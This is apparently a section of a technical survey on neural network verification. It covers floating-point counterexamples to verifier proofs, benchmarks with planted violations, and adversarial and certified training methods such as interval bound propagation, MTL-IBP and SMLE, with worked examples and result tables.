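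Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found counterexamples to properties that a complete verifier, MIPVerify, had "proved". They trained two small image classifiers against PGD and started from images for which the verifier had returned "robust":

1. Darken the image until the verifier can only just prove robustness.
2. Use the verifier to find the input in the region that comes closest to getting a different label.
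3. Change small patches of this input at random, by at most 0.0000002 per value, and keep each change that brings the wrong label closer. Repeat for 1,000 rounds.

The last stage uses the simplest kind of gradient-free search. This suits the task because rounding causes the tiny rises and falls in the output, and the gradient doesn't reflect rounding.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the networks' convolution layers. They found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases, all exactly within the region. The fastest method, Winograd convolution, has larger rounding errors and failed in 32 of its 64 cases, while the most reliable method failed in eight. In 18 cases, the network mislabelled the input from the verifier before any random changes.

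The attack picks a brightness at which the proof barely succeeds, so these images are not typical. An image chosen in advance usually has more room for error. But someone who can choose the input can look for borderline cases, and the "proof" gives no protection against that.

Jia and Rinard warn that leaving a margin for rounding, such as proving robustness for ε = 0.1 but claiming it only for 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because the effect of rounding can be much larger in some networks. They built a network whose two outputs are always 0 and 10⁻⁷ in exact arithmetic. CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation, proves that the second output is always larger. In practice, rounding can make the first output larger, and they found counterexamples with all five ways of computing the convolution. Multiplying both outputs by ten million would give scores of ordinary size.

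A margin protects a proof against rounding error if someone has bounded that error. The 25-point proof for the safe bump has no margin, because its upper bound on the score can be exactly zero. A 6 by 6 grid lowers the bound to about −0.04, a margin far larger than the rounding error in a network with five units and small weights. For larger networks, some verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up throughout the calculation. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding in this sense on ordinary processors. Even then, a proof applies only to programs that compute the network the way the verifier assumes.

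Another approach is to analyse the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for several general software verifiers on 912 problems. Without models of the mathematical library functions, ESBMC solved 162 problems correctly and left the other 750 undecided. CBMC solved 371 but also reported 121 violations that don't exist.

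Rounding affects every proof in the same way, whether the proof uses samples and a Lipschitz constant, bound propagation, or branch and bound. Counterexamples and random samples avoid this problem if they come from running the program that people will use. Any violation found this way is real for that program, and the bound on p, the share of inputs that are violations, includes violations caused by rounding.

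### Networks with planted counterexamples

It is harder to tell whether a search that found nothing was any good, because the right answer is usually unknown. A fair test needs properties that are false but look true. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks for this purpose:

1. Draw 20 random inputs, label each 0 or 1 at random, and put a box around each. In ten of the boxes, pick a point close to a corner and give it the opposite label. These are the planted counterexamples.
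2. Train the network to give each planted point its wrong label, with a target margin of only 0.01. A large margin would make the point easier to find.
3. In every round of training, also run PGD in all 20 boxes and train the network to label the resulting inputs correctly. Reuse the inputs from the last 300 rounds, because training on new ones alone can undo what the network learned from the old ones.
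4. After training, attack each box with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. Keep only the planted counterexamples in boxes where neither attack finds a violation.

Reusing old inputs was essential. In a test on four kinds of network, training that didn't reuse them produced no hidden counterexamples.

The full benchmark has 26 networks with 10 to 75 inputs. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 stayed hidden. The gradient-free Square Attack, run as part of AutoAttack, also missed all 206. Another 260 properties have no planted counterexample, so a developer can't assume that every property is false.

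The hidden violations are extremely narrow. In one network with 25 inputs and boxes of side length 1, the planted points were on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified input. If a patch of violations were that narrow in every direction, it would fill about one part in 10⁸² of the box, and neither random nor quasi-random points would hit it in practice.

The benchmark exposed errors in three verifiers. Two of them, αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT, returned "holds" for false properties of networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of values with their averages. The error was in a software library that both use, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. The library handled the patches as if they never overlapped or left gaps, which its developers have since fixed.

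The third was the 2023 version of Marabou, which wrongly reported 19 of 20 false properties of transformer networks as proved. In that year's competition, it had also returned "holds" for every property in the transformer benchmark, where no tool found a counterexample. That result later turned out to be unsound. ACT's 200 "holds" answers on the 2026 transformer benchmark warrant the same caution.

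A verifier can pass the test despite a serious error, so passing is weaker evidence than failing. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT by making them discard some of the pieces that branch and bound should have checked. On four networks, the verifiers first returned a false "holds" only when they discarded 38 to 45% of new pieces.

### Planted counterexamples in the 2026 competition

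The competition used a new set of 60 properties on two networks, which have about 12,000 inputs according to the organisers' overview.

| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |

SuperSimple's PGD found no violations, although it had matched the best tools on several image benchmarks. n2v's search is also based on PGD but found 14, so the details of the attack probably matter. αβ-CROWN's developers designed the benchmark, which may have helped their tool. But Vibecheck comes from a different group and found 39 counterexamples, so a strong verifier can find most of the planted violations without that advantage. This is a large improvement on the original tests, where no verifier found more than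 a quarter of the hidden counterexamples on eight of the nine network types.

SobolBox did not enter this benchmark, so the competition did not test quasi-random search on planted counterexamples. The number of inputs would not have prevented SobolBox from entering. Its Sobol points would almost certainly have missed violations as narrow as those in the original benchmark, but its optimizers might have found some.

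### Signs of a weak search

A benchmark shows how a search performs on someone else's networks. Simple comparisons can reveal problems on one's own:

| Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Random samples find more violations than PGD | The gradient is zero or misleading |
| More restarts keep finding new violations | The search stopped too early |
| The success rate stays below 100% in a very large region | The search or its settings are faulty |
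| The success rate falls as the region grows | The step size or number of steps no longer fits the region |

PGD starts from random points and should improve on them. If random sampling finds more violations with the same number of queries, as in the bump example, the scores along each PGD run help to explain why. The score never changes if the gradient is zero, and it jumps around or falls if the gradient is misleading. Random sampling can also find more violations because they are common and PGD uses its queries on too few starts, so the comparison is worth repeating with more starts and fewer steps.

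To check whether a search has had enough restarts, one can keep doubling their number until the count of violated properties stops rising. If 100 restarts find violations for 40% of images and 1,000 find them for 60%, many of the remaining images probably have violations too. Changing the random seed is another test. When Zhou and colleagues ran αβ-CROWN on one network with five seeds, it found counterexamples for 55.6% to 66.7% of the false properties, depending on the seed. Stable results are less informative, since PGD finds none of the counterexamples in the original SoundnessBench even with 1,000 restarts.

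The large-region test works because we know the right answer in advance. If each pixel runs from 0 to 1 and can change by up to 1, the region around a handwritten seven contains every possible image, including pictures of threes. A violation must exist unless the classifier gives every image the same label, so a search that finds none is faulty.

A change of 0.5 per pixel is already enough to produce a violation for most images, because the region around every image then contains the plain grey image in which all pixels are 0.5. The classifier gives the grey image only one label, so the region around every correctly classified image from another class contains a violation. If the ten digits are equally common and all images are classified correctly, the success rate at ε = 0.5 should be at least 90%.

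Enlarging the region doesn't guarantee a violation for a property like those of ACAS Xu, so one can make the requirement stricter instead. For example, one can draw 10,000 random inputs, note the highest score and run the search for an input that scores at least as high, without giving it the samples. One of the samples already has that score, so a failure points to a weakness in the search.

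## Training a network with each kind of search

Developers can use a search to improve a network as well as to test it. In adversarial training, they search for a violation near each training input and then adjust the weights so that the network does better there. Certified training replaces the search with a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss near each input. A training run repeats the search or bound calculation millions of times, so a method that is fast enough for a single check may be far too slow for training.

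### Two nested problems

Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, trace the idea to robust optimization, which plans for the worst data in a given set. Training then has one problem inside another:

minimise over the weights w: the average of [ max over x in P of ℓ(w, x) ]

Here ℓ is the training loss, P is the region around a training example, and the average runs over all the examples. For a classifier with two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + eˢ), where s is the local robustness score, so the input with the highest score also has the highest loss. Each round of training works like this:

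1. Take a batch of training examples and keep the weights fixed.
2. For each example, search its region for the input with the highest loss.
3. Keep those inputs fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small step against this gradient.

Step 2 can use PGD, Sobol points, Square Attack or any other search. Step 3 always uses ordinary gradients, because networks have too many weights for a gradient-free method to handle efficiently. The drone controller of Flinkow and colleagues has six inputs but 2,561 weights. One backward pass gives all 2,561 derivatives, while estimating them by changing one weight at a time would take 2,562 queries.

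Step 3 treats the worst input as a constant, although changing the weights might change which input is worst. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, justifies this if the loss varies smoothly with the weights, the region is closed and bounded, and there is only one worst input. The gradient of the worst-case loss then equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that input, so the search itself needs no derivative.

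For example, let the loss be w · x, with one weight w and one input x between −1 and 1. For positive w, the worst input is x = 1 and the worst-case loss is w, which has slope 1. Fixing x at 1 and differentiating w · x with respect to w gives the same slope. At w = 0 all inputs tie, and the worst-case loss |w| has a kink, so it has no single gradient there. ReLU networks also have kinks, so they don't fully meet the theorem's conditions, but training usually works anyway.

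### How accurate the inner search must be

In the same example, a search that misses the worst input can make the update too small or move the weight in the wrong direction. Suppose w = 2 and each update subtracts 0.1 times the slope from the weight. At the worst input, x = 1, the slope is 1 and w falls to 1.9. If the search stops at x = 0.5, the slope is 0.5 and w falls only to 1.95. If it stops at x = −0.5, the slope is −0.5, so w rises to 2.05 and the worst-case loss increases.

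Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measure how far a search is from finished by the largest gain in loss that the gradient predicts anywhere in the region. Suppose the region is the unit square and the search stops at (0.9, 0.2), where the gradient of the loss is (3, −1). The largest predicted gain comes from raising the first input by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.2, which gives 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.5. Computing this number takes only one backward pass, even if the search used no gradients.

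If every inner search ends with a remaining gain of at most δ, then after T updates with a suitable step size

average squared gradient of the worst-case loss ≤ 4σ√(AΔ/T) + 5M²δ/μ.

In the first term, σ measures the noise from using small batches, A measures how quickly the gradient of the worst-case loss can change, and Δ is how far the initial loss is above the minimum. Four times as many updates halve this term. The second term doesn't depend on T, so longer training can't make up for a poor search.

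To derive the second term, the proof assumes that the loss curves downward around the worst input by at least μ in every direction. An input with remaining gain δ is then at most √(δ/μ) from the worst one. If the weight gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved, its error is at most M√(δ/μ), so its squared error is at most M²δ/μ.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a weak search is enough early in training but that later stages need a more accurate one, so they lower the permitted δ as training proceeds.

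The curvature assumption excludes the hardest cases for PGD. On the flat plain of the bump example, both the gradient and δ are zero, although the peak is higher by 1. The bound covers a search that stops too early while climbing towards the global maximum, but not one that climbs towards a lower local maximum or gets stuck in a flat region.

Training can recover from some of these failures because it repeats the search many times. Suppose the height of the bump is a trainable weight. A PGD run from one random start lands on the plain 92% of the time and leaves the height unchanged. The other 8% of runs lower it, so the bump shrinks over a few thousand updates.

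If a fixed set of points misses the bump once, it will keep missing it. The 5 by 5 grid misses a bump centred at (0.4, 0.4) in every round, so the bump's height never changes. Reusing the same Sobol points in each round has the same weakness. Shifting all the points by a new random amount before every update avoids this and keeps them evenly spread.

### Training on a logical requirement

In their experiments, Flinkow and colleagues combine the two parts of a quantified property in one objective:

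λ · (prediction loss) + (1 − λ) · max over x in P of (loss of the requirement).

PGD searches the box P, and GradNorm adjusts the balance λ during training. For the second loss, DL2 is compared with fuzzy logic, which gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

The first case is the earlier digit classifier, whose output may change by at most 0.05 when each pixel changes by up to 0.3. PGD took 20 steps from each of 30 starting points. The table gives percentages of test images.

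| Training | Correct label | Requirement holds at a random point | Requirement holds at the point PGD finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.30 | 85.64 | 0.49 |
| With DL2 | 96.96 | 98.08 | 92.38 |
| With fuzzy logic | 86.27 | 99.15 | 92.18 |

DL2 raised the PGD figure by almost 92 percentage points, but the classifier made more than four times as many mistakes on unchanged images. Fuzzy logic gave about the same PGD figure but almost 20 times as many mistakes as ordinary training. Flinkow and colleagues picked the best of the last ten epochs (passes through the training data) by multiplying the three test figures together, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. The product is still a sensible criterion, because a useless network that gives every image the same output satisfies the requirement perfectly.

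Their second case is a small network that steers a gliding drone along a sloping line by shifting its centre of mass. The output is the position of that centre, between 0.181 and 0.193. Four requirements specify what the controller must do:

| Situation | Requirement | Ordinary | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line | Pitch down (at least 0.187) | 34.38 | 98.44 | 98.44 |
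| Close to the line, at a suitable angle | Stay between 0.184 and 0.19 | 0 | 95.31 | 82.81 to 85.94 |
| Just above the line, fast and pitching down quickly | Pitch up (at most 0.187) | 0 | 95.31 | 92.19 |
| Close to the line | Output changes by at most 0.3 times the distance moved | 0 | 71.88 | 93.75 |

The last three columns give the percentage of cases in which PGD found no violation. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, so the test set probably contained only 64 inputs, in which case 98.44% means PGD found a violation for one of them. The second row gives a range for fuzzy logic because Flinkow and colleagues tried four versions of it.

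The controller also became less accurate. With ordinary training, its typical error was 3% of the output range. DL2 raised this to between 5.5% and 15%, depending on the requirement, and fuzzy logic raised it to 18% on the last one.

The third row contains an inconsistency. The paper defines "fast" as a forward speed of at most −0.3 metres per second, but the stated speeds run from 0.97 to 3.49. No input would meet that condition, so the requirement would hold automatically. But the ordinary network failed at every random point, so the experiment must have used a different region from the one in the paper.

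After training, random points satisfied all four requirements in 100% of cases, while PGD still found violations in up to 28%. A random sample that found plenty of violations before training may therefore find none afterwards, even if many remain.

The PGD figures aren't guarantees either. Using PGD for both training and testing is also risky, because training may make violations harder for PGD to find without removing them. Testing with a search not used in training, such as Square Attack, would reduce this risk.

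Networks trained with PGD can still violate the properties being checked, as the safeNLP benchmark shows. According to Ladner and colleagues, its designers trained the sentence classifiers with PGD inside the kind of boxes that the benchmark checks. Even so, 662 of its 1,080 properties have a known violation.

### Replacing PGD in the inner search

For the drone, PGD took 50 steps from each of 80 starts, or 4,000 steps per search in a space of six inputs. Using 4,000 points to cover the region instead would leave a covering radius of at least 0.125 on a unit box, however the points were placed. A violation region would be guaranteed to contain a sample only if it included a cube whose sides were a quarter of each input's range. Leaving out the backward passes might allow 12,000 points instead of 4,000, but this would lower the smallest possible radius only to about 0.10.

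Sampling is more useful at the start of training. The third requirement, which the network had not been trained to meet, failed at every random point, so one query per update would have been enough to find a violation. As training removes the common violations, random sampling stops finding the rest, and PGD is needed. Starting with random points and switching to PGD would also fit the advice of Wang and colleagues to begin with a weak search.

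Methods that estimate gradients from queries are less useful during training, because whoever trains the network has its weights. Gradient-free search also does not solve the problem of layers that round their values. Rounding blocks derivatives with respect to earlier weights as well as inputs, so the weight update still needs a smooth substitute for the rounding.

A gradient-free search makes sense when the part of the system without useful derivatives comes before the network. In the driving study by Dreossi and colleagues, for example, a search can vary the three numbers that describe a scene without differentiating the image generator. The image it finds then becomes an ordinary training image, and computing the weight gradient requires differentiating only the classifier.

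In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues used several kinds of sampling, including Halton points, to find pictures that a car detector got wrong, then added them to the training set and retrained the detector. This is direct evidence that quasi-random search can supply training examples, but they searched between training runs, not at every update. Flinkow and colleagues used PGD throughout, so their results don't show whether another inner search would have produced a safer controller.

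### Training on an interval bound

Certified training needs no inner search. Interval bound propagation gives a proven upper limit uⱼ on how far each wrong output j can exceed the right one anywhere in the region. Putting these limits into the usual classification loss gives

ℓ_IBP = log(1 + Σ e^(uⱼ)), summed over the wrong classes j.

The loss computed from certified bounds is never lower than the true worst-case loss. The bounds are calculated with sums, products and ReLUs, so one backward pass through the calculation gives the gradient for the weights.

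The drawback is that this loss also penalises networks for loose bounds. In the earlier example, x runs from 1 to 3, y runs from 2 to 4, and two hidden units compute 2x + y and x + 2y. Suppose the wrong output exceeds the right one by the second unit minus the first, which is y − x. The true maximum of this difference is 3, but its interval bound is 7, so the loss is log(1 + e⁷), or about 7.00. A network that computes y − x directly has an exact bound of 3 and a loss of about 3.05.

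The two networks give the same output for every input in the box, yet training strongly favours the second. In a deep network, the easiest way to tighten the bounds is often to shrink weights or avoid features that partly cancel, even when those features help distinguish images. Researchers call this effect of the interval loss over-regularisation.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged images that the network labels correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves the network robust. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, interval training gave 67.49% standard accuracy and 55.99% certified accuracy.

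Tighter bounds usually give worse results in training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the loosest bounds being relatively smooth. With tighter bounds, the loss can jump as the weights change, which makes it harder to minimize by gradient descent. Even interval training has to be phased in gradually. The original method began with the ordinary loss and a tiny region, then increased both the region and the weight of the interval loss over hundreds of epochs.

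PGD training has the opposite weakness. De Palma trained a classifier against a ten-step PGD attack with changes of up to 2/255. Its standard accuracy was 88.23%, and it still classified 73.26% of images correctly under AutoAttack. But the verifier, given up to ten minutes per image, proved robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The true share of robust images could be anywhere between 1.2% and 73.26%. For a network trained with a combination of attacks and interval bounds, the verifier proved robustness for 64.4% of the same 500 images.

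### Mixing the bound with an attack

A simple way to combine the two losses is MTL-IBP, which takes a weighted average:

ℓ = (1 − α) · ℓ_attack + α · ℓ_IBP.

Here ℓ_attack is the loss at the input that PGD finds. With α = 0 this is ordinary adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure interval training. Since ℓ_attack underestimates the true worst-case loss and ℓ_IBP overestimates it, an average of the two can come close to it.

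Suppose the attack in the y − x example stops at an input where the difference is 2. The attack loss is 2.13, the true worst-case loss is 3.05 and the interval loss is 7.00. With α = 0.1 the average is 2.61, and with α = 0.19 it almost equals the true worst-case loss. Nobody knows the right α in advance, and the average can be too low, so it proves nothing about the network and a verifier has to check the network after training.

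In practice α is often small. Melis and colleagues used a loss of the same form on TinyImageNet, a set of images in 200 classes, and varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05. As α fell, standard accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network became better at the task, then dropped sharply once the bounds became too loose for the verifier.

Another method, SABR, computes the interval bound over a smaller box around the input that the attack finds. In the y − x example, the worst input is (1, 4). A box with x from 1 to 1.5 and y from 3.5 to 4 gives a bound of 4 instead of 7. SABR also gives up the guarantee during training, since the rest of the region might contain a worse input.

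Two recent methods add a teacher, a network already trained against PGD. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to compute internal features similar to the teacher's. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the new network to match its class probabilities under attack to the teacher's probabilities on the unchanged image. If the teacher gives the right class 80% and a wrong class 10%, the ideal gap between the new network's raw outputs for those two classes is ln 8, or about 2.1. The usual attack loss would keep increasing the gap without limit.

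The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent, as Melis and colleagues report them.

| Training method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

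Mixing in an attack raises both standard and certified accuracy by more than 8 points at 2/255. At 8/255, it raises standard accuracy by almost 6 points but hardly changes certified accuracy.

SortNet instead uses a special architecture with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so no output can change by more than ε within the region. One query at the original image then proves robustness if the right output exceeds every other by more than 2ε. This is the proof from samples, but with one sample instead of a huge grid and without a loose estimate of the constant. SortNet gives the best certified accuracy at 8/255, but at 2/255 restricting the architecture hurts accuracy more than it helps.

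The newest methods differ too little to rank with confidence. AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 is 0.48 points above CC-Dist's. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist themselves, it reached only 59.80%, so the choice of teacher and settings can change the result by ten times that difference.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, used Bayesian optimization to choose α, the learning rate and the other settings, and compared each method's whole range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. Fully verifying every candidate would have taken too long, so they used a fast incomplete verifier in place of the complete one during the search. For most methods, they found better settings than earlier papers had reported. The gains from recent methods were smaller than those papers had suggested. SABR generally did best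 when standard accuracy mattered more, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy mattered more.

Gradient-free search is well suited to choosing training settings because there are few of them, each query requires an entire training run, and certified accuracy has no useful gradient with respect to the settings.

### Checking the trained network

One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses six networks from recent certified training. Before the competition, its designer ran αβ-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues give the results:

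| Data and largest pixel change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

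The normal network at 2/255 has higher standard and certified accuracy than any method in the previous table. At 8/255 its certified accuracy is slightly below AD-CERT's, but its standard accuracy is 3.5 points higher.

The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, after almost 35 days of computing in total. These timeouts make it hard to tell which network is safer. At 2/255 the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but including timeouts raises its possible accuracy to 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the normal network. The wide network may therefore be robust on more images but harder to verify.

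Most of the remaining loss at 8/255 comes from violations rather than timeouts. Even if every undecided image were robust, the normal network would reach only 36.83%, so at least a third of the images it labels correctly have a violation within the permitted range.

### Certified training for logical requirements

The same approach can work for other properties. If the network computes the score in its last layers, interval propagation gives an upper bound on the score, and training can lower that bound.

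If the region is fixed, as in ACAS Xu, training and verification cover the same inputs, so a sound bound of zero or less at the end of training proves the property. Local robustness in image classification needs a separate proof for each new image, because each image has its own region.

Requirements with "or" create a new kind of looseness. Suppose a single input x runs from 0 to 1, and the requirement is that y₀ ≤ y₁ or y₀ ≤ y₂. The score is the smaller of y₀ − y₁ and y₀ − y₂. If these differences are x − 0.6 and 0.4 − x, the score peaks at −0.1, when x = 0.5, so the requirement holds. But each difference reaches 0.4 somewhere in the box, so interval propagation gives a bound of 0.4 on the score.

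Training on this bound would push one of the two outputs above y₀ across the whole box, although the network is already safe. For ACAS Xu property 2, it would favour a network in which the same advisory always scores at least as high as clear of conflict, although the property would also hold if different advisories did so in different situations.

Splitting the box at x = 0.5 removes the problem. The first difference is at most −0.1 when x is at most 0.5, and the second is at most −0.1 when x is at least 0.5, so two interval passes, one for each part, prove the requirement. CT-BaB, short for certified training with branch and bound, splits the region during training. It keeps a list of boxes, trains on their proven bounds and divides the boxes where the requirement is hardest to prove. Unlike MTL-IBP, it makes the training loss more accurate while keeping the guarantee.

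Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that includes a controller trained this way. The controller steers a simulated quadrotor, and a Lyapunov function must decrease along every permitted path so that the quadrotor settles where it should. The network has only six inputs, so splitting the box is practical.

### SMLE: building the bound into the network

*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2024) changes the network's architecture to avoid computing bounds for a large network. The layers before the last one turn the input into a list of features. Two small extra models, either constants or simple functions of the input, set a lower and an upper limit for each feature. The network clips the features to these limits before a final linear layer computes the output.

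A proof now has to cover only the final layer and the two small models. If the requirement holds for every combination of features within the limits, it holds for the network, no matter how complicated the first part is. Training combines ordinary updates with a search for violations:

1. Make an ordinary gradient update to the weights.
2. Use an optimization solver to search for an input and a combination of permitted features that violate the requirement.
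3. If there is one, make the smallest change to the final layer that removes it, and continue training.
4. At the end, repeat the search and the correction until the solver finds no violation or reaches a limit on the number of attempts.

Suppose there is one feature z, clipped to between 0 and 0.8, and the output 2z + 1 must be at most 2. The solver finds z = 0.8, where the output is 2.6. The smallest correction changes the slope to about 1.71 and the constant to about 0.63, which brings the output at z = 0.8 down to 2. The output is lower for every other permitted z, so this one correction guarantees that the output meets the requirement for all inputs.

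Francobaldi and Lombardi tested SMLE on nine artificial regression tasks, 25 time series and five datasets in which an item can have several labels. The requirements included limits on how much consecutive forecasts may differ and pairs of labels that must never occur together. Every SMLE network in the study passed the final check, although there is no proof that the corrections always succeed.

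They compared SMLE with two simpler approaches. Correcting the training data in advance left violations on more than half of the test examples in the worst cases. Correcting each output after the network computed it removed all violations but made prediction up to about 8,000 times slower. SMLE networks took about twice as long as ordinary ones and were usually close to both alternatives in accuracy.

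The check can still reject a safe network, because the limits may permit combinations of features that the first part never produces. Training then changes the final layer to remove violations that cannot occur. This over-regularises the network, though less severely than interval training does. The published version also doesn't fully account for rounding. Francobaldi and Lombardi exclude local robustness because its regions depend on inputs that arrive later.

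SMLE can handle some regions that a box cannot describe, because its input conditions can be any set of linear inequalities. They could express the original limits on the drone's height, for example. The linear version requires every output condition to hold at once, so it cannot express the "or" in ACAS Xu property 2. A developer could instead require weak left to score at least as high as clear of conflict throughout the region, which would guarantee property 2 but also forbid some safe behaviour.
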